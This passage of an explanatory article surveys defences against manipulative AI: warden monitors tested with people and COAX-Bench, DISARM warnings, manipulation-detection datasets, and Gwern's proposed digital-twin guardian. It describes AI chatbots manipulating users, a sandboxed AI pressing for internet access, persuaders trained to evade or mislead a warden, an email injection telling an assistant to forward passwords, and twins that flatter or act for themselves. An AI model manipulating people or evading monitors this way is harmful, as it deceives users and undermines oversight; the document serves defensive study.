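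Nobody knows what share of ordinary AI conversations is adversarial, but it has been measured in a few narrow settings. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, reply when a user says goodbye. In five apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 59%, and a sixth app had no such replies. The figure can't be used directly as *p* in the formula because it covers only single replies to farewells. But such large differences between similar apps suggest that a warden would do better if it were active only in some settings. Ruth might turn hers on for companies that want to sell her something and leave it off when she practises Spanish.

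### Weaker wardens against stronger persuaders

In the human study, a weaker model protected people against a stronger one. A guardian against extreme persuasion would probably have to do the same, because the most persuasive systems are likely to be new and expensive, while the guardians on people's phones would run on older or cheaper models.

To test this more widely, Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench, a set of 14 scenarios in which language models play every role, including the target. It includes versions of the four tasks from the human study. In other scenarios, a sales representative tries to sell a charity a premium subscription it doesn't need, a researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model with unresolved problems, and an AI in a sealed environment asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. The last scenario resembles the one the Oracle designs described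 earlier were meant for, except that the AI may write freely.

The researchers ran 16,212 simulations with seven model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. Each family had a strong, a middle and a weak member. In the main set of 9,408 runs, the strong member was the adversary and the weak one was the target. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade Claude Haiku 4.5. Adversaries succeeded in 34.7% of runs without a warden and 12.3% of runs with one. The warden also lowered benign agents' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. At these rates, the warden does more good than harm when more than about 40% of conversations are adversarial, if a successful manipulation is as bad as a failed benign attempt. If manipulation is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 6%. Both thresholds are at least twice as high as the corresponding thresholds for people.

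Showing the target only the warden's high-risk notes might avoid many false alarms with a modest loss of protection, though the study didn't test this. The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes in conversations with adversaries as in those with benign agents, but medium-risk notes were 15 percentage points more common with benign agents.

How capable the warden was made surprisingly little difference:

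| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the target) | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
| Strong (same model as the adversary) | 10.8% |

The strong wardens did significantly better than the weak ones, but the middle ones did not differ significantly from either. The weak warden was a second copy of the target model, yet it could stop most of the persuasion. It knew no more than the target and differed only in its job, which was to watch for manipulation instead of taking part in the conversation. This may be why a weak warden is enough here. An adversary has to keep the target's attention on its argument, while a warden can ignore the argument and look for signs of manipulation, such as sudden urgency.

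If a warden helps because its job differs from the target's, telling the target to be suspicious might work too. The researchers tried this by instructing targets to watch for urgency, flattery, guilt and claims that can't be checked. They compared these instructions with wardens from all seven families, using three of the strongest adversaries and three of the most easily persuaded targets. The instructions did about as well as some wardens, but several others did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B offered the best balance between stopping adversaries and leaving benign agents alone. Gemma 3 4B is small enough to run on a laptop, so users wouldn't have to send private conversations to another company.

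The content of the notes also seems to matter. In further simulations described in the appendix, some wardens could only send a fixed notice that the conversation was risky, without saying why. Adversaries succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could write a full note. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that explanations and recommendations are important, but say a study with people still has to confirm this.

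A model's general ability may also be a poor guide to how good a guardian it would be. *Under the Influence* (2026) had language models solve the puzzle game Sokoban while other models advised them, some with bad intentions. Skill at the puzzles, skill at persuading others and vigilance (telling good advice from bad) were separate abilities. A developer choosing a guardian would therefore have to test for vigilance directly rather than rely on scores from other tasks.

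These tests don't show that a weak guardian could cope with a far more capable persuader. Even the weakest wardens could follow everything said about candidates, funds and folders. If the argument were about a medical treatment that only the persuader understood, the warden might detect pressure but couldn't tell whether the claims were true. The adversaries' instructions also limited each message to two to four sentences, which helped the defence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limits on length and speed can remove an AI's advantage, and nobody has tested a warden against an adversary that can write 300 fact-filled words at a time.

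### Why simulated targets are poor stand-ins for people

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran the four tasks from the human study with language models as targets. No single model predicted people's decisions well. One reason is that a model tends to make the same decision almost every time it faces the same task, so repeated runs don't reproduce the variation among people. Averages over several models were closer to the human results, but many differences remained.

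Simulated targets differed most from people in how they reacted to the warden. They followed its advice against adversaries extremely closely, and its effect on them was similar to its effect on people only in the investment task. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and the simulated targets' instructions introduced the warden as a "security advisor", so the models may have treated its notes almost as orders. A person can find a note annoying, misread it or decide that she knows better. The researchers therefore recommend COAX-Bench for comparing wardens, but not for estimating how easily people are manipulated.

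This also weakens the findings that come only from simulation. Explanations may matter less to real people than to simulated ones, because people sometimes skip them, or more, because people want reasons before they change their minds. The results for weak and strong wardens are uncertain in the same way. The evidence on weak guardians protecting real people still comes from a single pair of models and 120 participants.

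### Warnings based on the persuader's own plans

No one has yet repeated the warden study with new participants. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) comes closest to a replication, but it tested a different kind of warning on more people. In the study, 488 Americans discussed an everyday question, such as how to manage their money, with an AI that secretly steered them towards a harmful view. About half of them used DISARM, a chat window that exposes manipulation. After the AI's third reply, the window showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and what hidden aim it served.

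Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the AI's view, compared with 3.3 points for those with it. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). A second research team, using a different persuasive model and kind of outcome, therefore also found that live warnings greatly reduce an AI's influence.

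But DISARM was given the persuader's tactics and didn't have to detect them. Before each reply, the persuasive AI wrote down which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and the tags came from this plan. A real persuader wouldn't share its plans. Smith and colleagues also tried to have a language model identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, hardly better than chance. The study shows how well warnings can work when the software is given the persuader's tactics. It couldn't measure false alarms, because all the participants talked with a manipulative AI.

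Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the people who used DISARM, and 40.5% contained no resistance. People argued with what the AI said about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi, in *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI*, describe a "recognition-behaviour gap", in which people notice manipulation but fail to protect themselves. Something similar may have happened here. DISARM lowered participants' trust in the AI's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice. Still, their beliefs moved much less, so someone can keep chatting politely without being convinced.

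Participants had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't leave early, which might have been the safest response to learning that the AI was manipulating them. Smith and colleagues worry that a good warning system could act as a "protective honeypot" by making it seem safe to keep talking with a manipulative AI. A warden could have the same effect. Ruth might stay in a conversation she would otherwise have ended, because she relies on her phone to tell her when something is wrong.

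### Detecting manipulation in dialogue

The classifier in the DISARM study failed at a task that other researchers have also found hard. An early dataset, *MentalManip* (2024), consists of film dialogues in which annotators marked manipulation and the techniques used. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports how well language models could name specific techniques in those dialogues. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases the detector finds, and is 1 for a perfect detector. No method scored above 0.16 for denial, evasion, feigned innocence or rationalisation.

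Films are a poor guide to how chatbots manipulate people, so *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 553 conversations between a chatbot and a user, written by three language models. The conversations cover purchases, personal decisions, referendums and controversial opinions. Some of the chatbots were told to use a particular manipulation tactic, such as peer pressure or guilt, while others were told only to persuade or only to help. Seven annotators from the general public, who had all passed a screening test, judged the conversations. They saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to manipulate, 75% where it was told to persuade, and 10% where it was told to help.

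The 75% figure means a company that tells its chatbot to be persuasive may get manipulation without asking for it. A guardian that looks for manipulation would then often catch it. False alarms are hard to eliminate, because if people see manipulation in 10% of helpful conversations, software that agreed with them perfectly would still flag some honest assistants. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative, but much less on which tactic it used. When Contro and colleagues tested automatic detectors, a small model trained on their data did about as well as Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they considered neither reliable enough for real-world use.

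Detecting product recommendations that the user didn't ask for may be easier than judging whether a chatbot is being manipulative. Deol, Contro and Brandao, in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, generated 630 conversations for training software to distinguish recommendations the user requested from those the chatbot slipped in. A guardian that could do only this would still be useful to Ruth, who asked for a repair and was offered a ten-year cover plan.

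Even perfect detection of manipulation would be a poor guide to how much a conversation changes someone's mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked an AI for everyday advice. The AI had a hidden harmful aim in some conversations, a hidden beneficial aim in others, and no hidden aim in the rest. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation and related faults. All but one of the scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The remaining score, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

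In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite with a simulated user. They had 13 models advise the user in 1,000 scenarios, scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies, and rated how well the user kept its own judgement. The more manipulation there was, the less the user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. Part of the difference is statistical, because Yue and colleagues compared averages over 200 conversations, in which individual differences cancel out. But GPT-4o also played the user and judged both the manipulation and the resistance. As the user, it may have become less resistant to exactly the messages it would call manipulative as the judge. Real people may not respond this way, so a developer who tuned a guardian on simulated users could end up with one that flags the wrong messages.

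A guardian could instead try to predict the effect on the person. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the full conversation and the person's initial belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, which is much better than the detectors but still far from reliable. The best model was wrong by 14 points on average. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference, which suggests that such a guardian wouldn't need to collect them.

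But good arguments change beliefs too, so the guardian would also have to judge whether the influence is manipulative, and human annotators still disagree about that.

### Persuaders that adapt, and persuaders with more time

The adversary's instructions in the warden study don't mention a warden, and no one had trained it to get past one. A company or criminal could train a persuader in conversations that include a warden, and reward it only when the target gave in without receiving a warning. The persuader would probably learn to avoid urgency, guilt and false authority, which the warden's instructions list. It could still select only true facts that support its side, and in the political experiments facts worked better than any other strategy. It might also learn to write text that misleads the warden. The reduction from 65.4% to 30.4% is therefore best read as the protection a new defence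 offers before anyone has had a reason to defeat it.

The conversations were also short, and the participants had no history with the AI, so we can learn little from the results about an AI that earns trust over months, or about whether people keep reading a warden's notes after many false alarms. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* covers a somewhat longer period. It studies whether a language model can spot malicious behaviour in records of a real team of people and AI agents over 25 rounds. This is closer than a single chat to working with an assistant, but still far shorter than the year or more in which someone might come to depend on one.

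The participants also had little to lose, because nobody had to work with the candidate they hired and the funds weren't real. Higher stakes could make people more careful, so that an adversary would succeed less often and a warden would have less to prevent. But they could also make people feel fear and hope, which someone choosing a fund in a paid study hardly feels, and give a manipulator more emotion to exploit.

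The order of the steps becomes a weakness against extreme persuasion. The warden's note comes too late to stop an input that works as soon as the target reads it, and a persuader that relies on argument gets another turn after the note. The simulated targets had strict instructions never to mention the warden's advice to the other party, but real people are likely to mention it. If Ruth tells the chatbot that her phone has called it manipulative, the chatbot can explain at length why the phone is wrong, while the warden has only two or three sentences to answer.

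## A guardian trained to imitate its user

A guardian could avoid that argument by keeping the chatbot away from Ruth. Some families already protect a relative this way. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI under his first name, describes a case in *Guardian Angels* (2026). His great-aunt got so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself to answer the phone, so her daughter screened everything for her.

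Gwern proposes a digital twin that could do the daughter's job for anyone. It would be a language model trained to imitate one person's values, preferences and judgement. Ruth's twin would read each message before she did, hold back scams and propaganda, deal with the repair company for her, and leave a decision to her only when it couldn't predict what she would want.

But the daughter is useful because she can stay calm when a caller has frightened her mother. A perfect copy of the mother would fall for the same calls, so a twin has to copy what its principal wants without copying how easily a stranger can fool her. Gwern writes that the twin imitates its principal "but with higher quality", and much of the criticism concerns how anyone would achieve that.

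There is no evidence yet that a twin protects anybody. Gwern has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to build one, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He labels his confidence in the proposal "possible". In summer 2026 he was working on a prototype but had published no results, and no one else appears to have run a trial. For the prototype, he is training an existing model on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. He plans to judge it by whether it can turn a one-sentence idea into an essay he would publish, so even complete success would be little evidence that a twin can protect people from scams.

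The term "digital twin" may also overstate how closely a guardian matches its user. Engineers use it for a computer model that precisely mirrors a physical system, and *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* asks whether it is dangerously misleading when companies apply it to people. An engineer can check a simulated engine's temperature against a sensor on the real one, but no instrument can measure Ruth's values, and she may be unsure of some of them herself.

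### Learning from everything the user writes

The weights of an ordinary chatbot, the numbers that determine what it writes, stay fixed once the developer has finished training it. What it knows about a particular user sits in its prompt or in short notes. Gwern wants the twin's weights to change continually, using an older technique called dynamic evaluation:

1. The model assigns a probability to every word that the user might write next.
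2. The user writes a word.
3. The software adjusts the weights slightly, so that the model would give that word a higher probability if the same situation came up again.

In symbols, the basic rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *c*ₜ; θₜ).

Here θₜ is all the model's weights before the update, *x*ₜ is the word the user wrote, *c*ₜ is everything that came before it, and *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the company offers Ruth its cover plan, and the model gives a 5% probability that she will answer "no". If she does, the update might raise that probability to 8%. After enough refusals, the model would predict that she will refuse.

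A twin would retain its user's corrections, which would fix something that annoys Gwern about current systems. If he spends an hour correcting a chatbot with fixed weights, the correction is lost when the session ends, and an attack that has worked once can work again.

A model that trains on new text can lose older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Gwern considers it largely solved, because large models have spare capacity and developers can mix some old text into the new. He estimates the overhead at perhaps 5%. In the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels*, one commenter wanted him to address the view that forgetting remains a major barrier and may need a breakthrough. Another doubted that anyone can yet make a continually updated model competitive with the best fixed ones.

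Gwern himself points out a different weakness, which is that models often fail to apply a fact they learned in training, although they apply it easily when it is in the prompt. A twin trained on Ruth's refusal of a ten-year boiler plan might still sign her up for a three-year phone contract. He would therefore have the twin write commentary on her messages, including paraphrases, questions and answers, and train on that as well. The twin might write that Ruth dislikes long contracts, but if she refused the boiler plan only because she was moving house, it would be training itself on a mistake.

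The updates also more than triple the cost of running a model, by Gwern's estimate. He advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at first, with cheaper versions later. Someone like his great-aunt probably could not afford the early versions.

### Choosing questions and knowing when to ask

Most of what people do in a day is predictable and reveals little about what they would do in an unusual situation, so the twin should also ask well-chosen questions. Suppose it needs to find the most Ruth would pay for a repair, somewhere between £0 and £1,024. If it starts by asking whether she would pay £512, then keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range, ten yes-or-no answers narrow her limit to a £1 range. Ten questions about random prices would leave a range of about £170 on average.

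Gwern says that choosing questions in this way can make errors shrink exponentially, while random sampling reduces them only with the square root of the number of answers. A note in the page's source text describes the passage as "hand-wavy". The price example works because it assumes that Ruth has an exact limit and always answers consistently, which is rarely true of real preferences.

For broader questions, he describes a method he already uses on himself. A model reads something he has written, generates many questions, and drafts several possible answers to each. It then picks the question that seems most interesting, often one whose answer it can't predict. One could measure a question's value afterwards by how much the answer changed the twin's written profile of its principal.

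The twin also needs a way to measure its uncertainty. Gwern proposes an ensemble, which is several models trained slightly differently. If three versions put the chance that Ruth would decline the cover plan at 97%, 95% and 96%, the twin declines it. But if they disagree about whether she would accept a reconditioned part, with estimates of 80%, 35% and 60%, the twin asks her. He hopes this could let a twin handle more than 99% of decisions alone, with its questions falling to a few hard ones a day.

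A commenter on LessWrong called this measure of confidence a linchpin of the scheme, because without it Ruth would have to review everything even moderately important. A persuader would also attack it. The three versions would have learned from the same messages, so they might share blind spots. A skilled fraudster could write a message that all three confidently misread, and Ruth would never get a question about it.

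### Why the twin needs corrections

The mathematical support for asking comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Gwern relies on *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, 2011), which explains why copying alone can go badly wrong. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a careful driver, which show the car only in the middle of the lane. When the program makes a small mistake and drifts towards the verge, it has no example of how to get back, so it makes more mistakes.

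Suppose Ruth's twin makes 100 decisions in a row and gets 1% wrong in situations like those it learned from. One wrong reply might take it into a negotiation that Ruth would never have entered, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining decision wrong. In that worst case, it would average about 37 mistakes over the 100 decisions.

In general, for *T* decisions and an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes without correction is at most *T*² × ε. With correction, Ross and colleagues show that the limit is *u* × *T* × ε, plus a term that stays small if training runs for enough rounds. Here *u* is the most damage, counted in wrong decisions, that one mistake could do if the expert took over immediately afterwards, and it is 1 in the table.

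| Decisions in a row | Limit without correction | Average in the worst-case example | Limit with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

Ross and colleagues' method, called DAgger, repeats four steps:

1. The program learns from the expert's past decisions.
2. It acts, and the software records the situations it gets into, including those that result from its own mistakes.
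3. The expert says what she would have done in each of them.
4. The program learns again from all the answers so far.

The program therefore learns how to recover. But the improvement depends on *u*, which is 1 only if Ruth can correct the mistake. If the twin sends her savings to a fraudster, she cannot get them back. If that one mistake is as bad as getting all 100 decisions wrong, then *u* is 100 and the limit with correction is 100 again. The guarantee is weakest for the irreversible mistakes that a guardian is most needed to prevent. A twin could reduce this risk by asking before every irreversible step, however confident it is.

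DAgger also needs the expert's answer for every situation the program encounters, whereas Gwern's twin would ask about very few. Later methods need fewer answers, and the same source text of his page lists some of them in a note he attributes to Anthropic's Claude. According to the note, such guarantees ensure only that the imitator becomes as good as its type of model can be, which may not be very good.

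The mathematics also assumes that the situations come from the same environment the program has been training in. A persuader can deliberately create a situation the twin has never seen, so the twin's 1% error rate on last year's messages does not predict how well it will handle a newly invented fraud.

### Would a twin obey a stranger?

Chatbots will do almost any job for almost anyone, and the security argument starts from this weakness. An assistant summarising Ruth's inbox may obey an email that tells the reader to forward all saved passwords to some address. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because it holds one person's permissions and someone else tricks it into using them. Developers can block particular attacks, but Gwern thinks they are hardly closer to a general solution than they were in 2021.

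He argues that a twin would have no reason to comply. It behaves like Ruth, and Ruth doesn't send her passwords to strangers when an email tells her to. To the twin, the sentence would just be an odd thing to find in an email. He acknowledges that this is speculation.

It seems plausible that a fixed identity would protect a guardian against crude attacks, but people have stable identities too, and fraudsters deceive them every day. A caller who tells the great-aunt that her grandson is in jail and needs bail money relies on her love for her grandson, which is part of who she is. A guardian with the same values would have the same reason to pay unless it were better than she is at spotting the lie, and a fixed identity wouldn't make it better at that.

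A fixed identity may even help the attacker. Gwern thinks the main differences between people's personalities and values may amount to only kilobits of information, so a twin could learn them without millions of words. A persuader could then learn them from just as little text. Gwern also expects a model without the usual chatbot character to be able to imitate anyone, real or imagined. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one reader asked whether a model could be trained to copy a successful scammer, and another replied that the proposal would amplify a scammer's work as easily as a thinker's. The scammer's twin could imitate Ruth and test messages on the imitation until one worked.

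A commenter on LessWrong made a more technical objection. Anthropic explains that a language model first learns to predict how documents continue, and becomes more than a predictor only through later training. The commenter argued that the character this training produces is a thin layer over a system that still tends to continue whatever text it is given. If so, replacing the assistant with Ruth would only change which attacks work. An attacker might pose as a new source of information about Ruth's personality, or teach the twin a "better" way to reflect on her preferences. Another commenter expected attacks to succeed if they faked the twin's earlier thoughts or changed its idea of the date.

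Experiments with ordinary assistants support part of this. Models tend to drift from their trained character when users ask them to reflect on their own workings or are emotionally vulnerable. Researchers reduced the drift by keeping the model's internal activity within a fixed range along one direction linked to the assistant character. A developer might find a similar direction for Ruth, but would have to adjust it as the twin learned, and the original method helped because the range was fixed.

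A better argument for twins is that they would differ from one another. One attack on a popular chatbot can work against millions of users, because they all talk with the same model. If each twin has its own weights, an attack designed for Ruth's twin may fail against her neighbour's. But a company would probably build all the twins from one underlying model, and the more similar they are, the less this protection helps.

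Researchers could test this by turning one copy of a model into Ruth's twin and another copy into an assistant with written notes about her. Both would receive the same messages, some containing crude instructions and others containing frauds tailored to Ruth. Gwern's argument predicts that the twin would do much better on the crude instructions, and the objections predict that it would do little or no better on the tailored frauds. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

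Another proposal from the LessWrong discussion would limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Instead of one complete copy, Ruth would have several partial ones, each with a narrow job, like a lawyer with a limited power of attorney. The copy that books repairs would know her address and her £300 limit but could not access her savings. It would also know less about her, so a thief would gain less by stealing it.

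### A copy is not always an ally

Gwern says a twin is trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal". Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that many preferences refer to the person who has them. Ruth wants her money spent on her own comfort, and a twin that copies that wish literally will want the money spent on its own comfort instead. Two people with identical tastes can likewise both want the last slice of cake. A Hacker News reader made the same point as a joke, imagining a twin that decides its user is an inefficient version of itself who is using up its computing budget.

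Gwern's answer rests on his view that personality, values and preferences define a person. He concludes that if a twin has captured these, its user can trust it as much as she trusts herself. This may reassure people who share his view, but it doesn't settle whose comfort the twin should put first.

The commenter who raised the problem suggested keeping the assistant, which could learn what Ruth values and act on it without pretending to be her. The assistant could use the prediction "Ruth would refuse this" as information, and "Ruth" would still refer to the real person. Developers could also concentrate their safety work on one character instead of millions. This approach seems to keep most of the benefit of knowing Ruth well, but it gives up Gwern's security argument, because strangers can give orders to an assistant.

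The same commenter objected to the phrase "with higher quality", arguing that an AI that imitates a real person would have to become smarter while staying loyal to her and keeping her values intact. Anyone who could do that reliably would have solved nearly all of the problem of aligning AI with human wishes, so the phrase leaves out the hardest step. Gwern concedes that he has no general solution. He thinks a twin can do without one, because it works for one person over one lifetime and can keep checking with her.

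### Preferences that conflict, and a twin that flatters

Checking with Ruth works only if she gives the same answer each time. One commenter asked what a twin should do for someone addicted to sports betting. The twin could find better odds or help the person stop, and the person wants both. Someone with doubts about their marriage might want help staying in it in March and leaving it in June.

Gwern would have the twin ask the user. But her answer may depend partly on when it asks. A gambler, for example, may answer differently over breakfast than in the middle of a match. A persuader could exploit this by approaching her at midnight, and a twin that then checked with her would get the answer that favors the persuader.

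Another commenter suggested letting users set their twins' priorities, refining them over time with the user's consent, and having companies build in firm limits, but admitted that these suggestions almost surely wouldn't solve every problem. Company limits conflict with Gwern's principle that no company constitution or terms of service should steer what happens between a twin and its principal. In his view, if Ruth's twin is to stop her from gambling, the instruction must come from Ruth.

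The guardian may also learn to flatter its user. One commenter who had tried to train models to match their own behaviour reported that the results were extremely biased, and found no way to tell a model that shared the user's goals from one that merely pleased the user. This is one person's report, without data, but there is a reason to expect the problem: one of Gwern's measures of success is how often the principal endorses what the twin does, and people often endorse what they like to hear.

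This means a guardian would miss the messages that Ruth already wants to believe. If she half suspects that her boiler needs replacing, a twin that shares her suspicion may see nothing wrong with a salesman who confirms it. Gwern does want twins to help people develop their ideals, and warns against settling for mediocrity. One commenter went further and proposed a "Guardian Devil" that argues against whatever its user plans to do. Another found that asking chatbots for criticism on specific points reduced flattery a lot, but doubted that most people could say where they need to be challenged.

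### Falling behind, and depending on the twin

A personal model might also be weaker than the systems it has to resist. One LessWrong commenter noted that home computers can't run the best openly available models, which themselves trail the best commercial ones. Gwern estimates the gap at 6 to 12 months. Most users would have to rent a twin in a data centre, where attackers could shut it down or turn it against its user.

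Gwern agrees that the twin shouldn't run on a home computer. He would put each twin on a tamper-proof rented server with an encrypted connection, and replace the underlying model whenever a better one appeared. The system would keep a permanent log of what the user wrote and did, so it could train each new model on the same history. A second commenter thought secure rented computing was difficult but achievable, and a third thought extra filters on the twin's inputs and outputs could make up for some of the difference in ability. The success of weak wardens against stronger persuaders is mildly encouraging, but a twin has to negotiate with the persuader and win, which is more than the noticing of pressure required of a warden.

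If the twin works well, Ruth may come to depend on it. One commenter compared the proposal to the whispering earring in a Scott Alexander short story, which always gives its wearer good advice, until he no longer thinks for himself. Another worried that twins would do most of the thinking while their owners hoped the twins would stay loyal.

A reply compared twins with AI coding tools. Some programmers accept whatever the tool writes and others make many of the decisions themselves, so users could choose how much to hand over to a twin. Gwern also expects people to spend their time on hard questions about what is worth doing. That might keep their general judgement sharp, but it gives them no practice at refusing a salesman. After five years without a sales call, Ruth might be easier to persuade when her twin is offline or when a persuader reaches her through her brother. No study has tested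 this, and she might instead resist better because daily pressure hasn't worn her down.

### When the principal is being persuaded

A twin that learns continually has a further problem if someone is slowly changing its principal's mind. Suppose an AI adviser gets past Ruth's twin by being useful. Over 60 weeks, her trust in it rises from 20 to 80 on a scale of 100, one point a week. Each week, the twin closes a tenth of the gap between its picture of her and her current view:

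*m*ₜ₊₁ = *m*ₜ + *a*(*r*ₜ − *m*ₜ),

where *r* is Ruth's trust, *m* is the twin's estimate of it, and *a* is 0.1. The gap grows at first and then levels off at the weekly change divided by *a*, which is 10 points. If the twin raises the alarm at 15 points, it stays silent for the whole 60 weeks, although Ruth's trust has risen by 60 points. It would have noticed a jump of 30 points in one week.

A twin that learns faster is worse at detecting that Ruth has changed, because it imitates the current Ruth more closely. If it closes half of the gap between them each week, it is never more than 2 points behind her.

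Gwern discusses value drift, a related problem in which an AI's values move away from those it started with. He says a twin's drift only has to be slow and subtle enough not to matter much within a lifetime, and that the twin can always ask its principal what is good. Asking works when the twin has drifted and Ruth hasn't. If the adviser has changed Ruth's values, her answer will reflect the change and give the twin another example to learn from. The result on corrections doesn't help either, because it assumes the expert's answers are right.

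The adviser's messages could influence the twin as well. Gwern's log would include documents that the twin takes in, and if the software trained on those as it trains on Ruth's words, anyone who could email her could change the twin a little. Developers could prevent this by updating the weights only on what Ruth writes, so that the adviser could change the twin only by influencing her writing.

A twin might even preserve a persuasive effect that has worn off in Ruth. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, most of the effect wore off within months. If the twin learned from Ruth the day after such a conversation, and the subject didn't come up again, it could still be acting on her temporary opinion a year later. It might also withhold articles that would have reminded her of her earlier view.

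The log makes a partial remedy possible, although Gwern doesn't propose it. Because the system could retrain a twin from any point, Ruth could keep one trained only on what she wrote up to last January. If she were about to move her savings, the software could compare the old twin's answer with the current one's and alert her if they differed. A difference wouldn't show whether she had been manipulated or had learned something true, and many sensible changes of mind would also trigger the alert. But she would find out that her views had changed, which someone persuaded over 60 weeks might not have noticed.

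Ruth could also set rules in advance, for example that the twin must wait a week and call her brother before sending more than £1,000 to anyone new, whatever she tells it at the time. Such a rule comes from her, so it fits Gwern's principle. But it would delay her payment in a real emergency, and it would do little good if the adviser had persuaded her brother too.

### Follow-up since the proposal

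Envisioning's *LLM Guardian Angel* (2026), an entry in a technology institute's online glossary, wrongly reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab adopted Gwern's idea in a July 2026 manifesto and listed it as one of its technical directions. The manifesto, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, doesn't include guardian angels among its four directions, which are training strong models, building tools that let people customise them, developing better interfaces, and publishing research. It cites Gwern once, for the claim that a central model becomes vulnerable to repeated attacks if prompts can greatly change its behaviour.

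Thinking Machines agrees with Gwern that people's values should be in a model's weights rather than only in its prompt. But it writes mainly about organisations and their expert knowledge, and it wants people to work alongside AI, not to have an AI imitate them. It is also making a long-term bet on models that people can talk with and interrupt live, whereas Gwern lists fast voice interfaces among the goals that a guardian project should avoid.

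Another follow-up concerns how to measure how good a twin is. Gwern doesn't believe in public benchmarks for this, because only the principal can judge whether the twin did what she would have done. He would track one person over a long time and record how well the twin predicts her words, how much she edits its drafts, and how often it asks unnecessary questions. These are reasonable measures of imitation but poor measures of protection, because a principal who has fallen for a fraud will also approve of a twin that fell for it.

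One reader who responded to the proposal wants to test twins for people who haven't written millions of words. The reader built a program that records the screen and a webcam four times a second, along with everything typed or clicked. It had collected about eight hours of recordings, at roughly a gigabyte an hour, when the reader described it. The reader plans to turn the recordings into a benchmark, but there are no results yet. A twin might see ten posts from a past Twitter session and predict which ones the user opened, or see a technical paper and predict which sections the user read.

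The scoring would need care. If a user opens one post in ten, a twin that always predicts "not opened" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything about the user. People also click on things they wouldn't choose on reflection. A twin that predicted every click correctly could identify the headlines Ruth can't resist, which is information a persuader would also want.

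## Software that re-ranks or filters a user's feed

Social media companies predict what people will click on and use the predictions to order the posts in each user's feed. *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought on AI tools for better decisions, describes most feeds as built for engagement, meaning the clicks and viewing time that bring in advertising money.

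A feed can mislead Ruth even if every post in it is honest. Suppose people in her town write 1,000 posts in a week, 50 of them about burglaries. If burglaries hold readers' attention, the ranking software might put 20 of those posts among the 60 she reads. Burglaries then make up a third of her feed instead of a twentieth, and she may conclude that the town has become dangerous. A firm that sells alarms could have the same effect by having an AI find real burglaries and post about them.

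A guardian that checked each post separately for manipulation would let all 20 through. It has to look at the whole selection to notice a problem, and change the selection to correct it. Doing so could help with the online group where AI wrote some of the posts about Ruth's cover plan, but not with what her brother tells her over dinner.

### A wrapper around the platform's own ranking

A 2022 post on LessWrong proposed guardians that act as wrappers around existing feeds. The platform would still choose posts for engagement, but the wrapper would rearrange them for the user's longer-term good. It might remove bickering from someone's Twitter feed, keep YouTube on maths lectures, or let someone enjoy 20 minutes of TikTok without spending the whole evening on it. Unlike an app blocker, which can only shut the service off, a wrapper is meant to keep what the person likes about it.

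In a web browser, a wrapper could work in four steps:

1. The platform sends a batch of posts.
2. The wrapper intercepts the batch before the browser displays it.
3. A model scores each post.
4. The wrapper reorders the posts or hides some of them, and the user sees the result.

A wrapper has an advantage over the warden, whose notes came after the message, because the scoring happens before the user reads anything. A wrapper could stop even an input that takes effect as soon as someone reads it, provided that the scoring model recognised the input and wasn't vulnerable to it.

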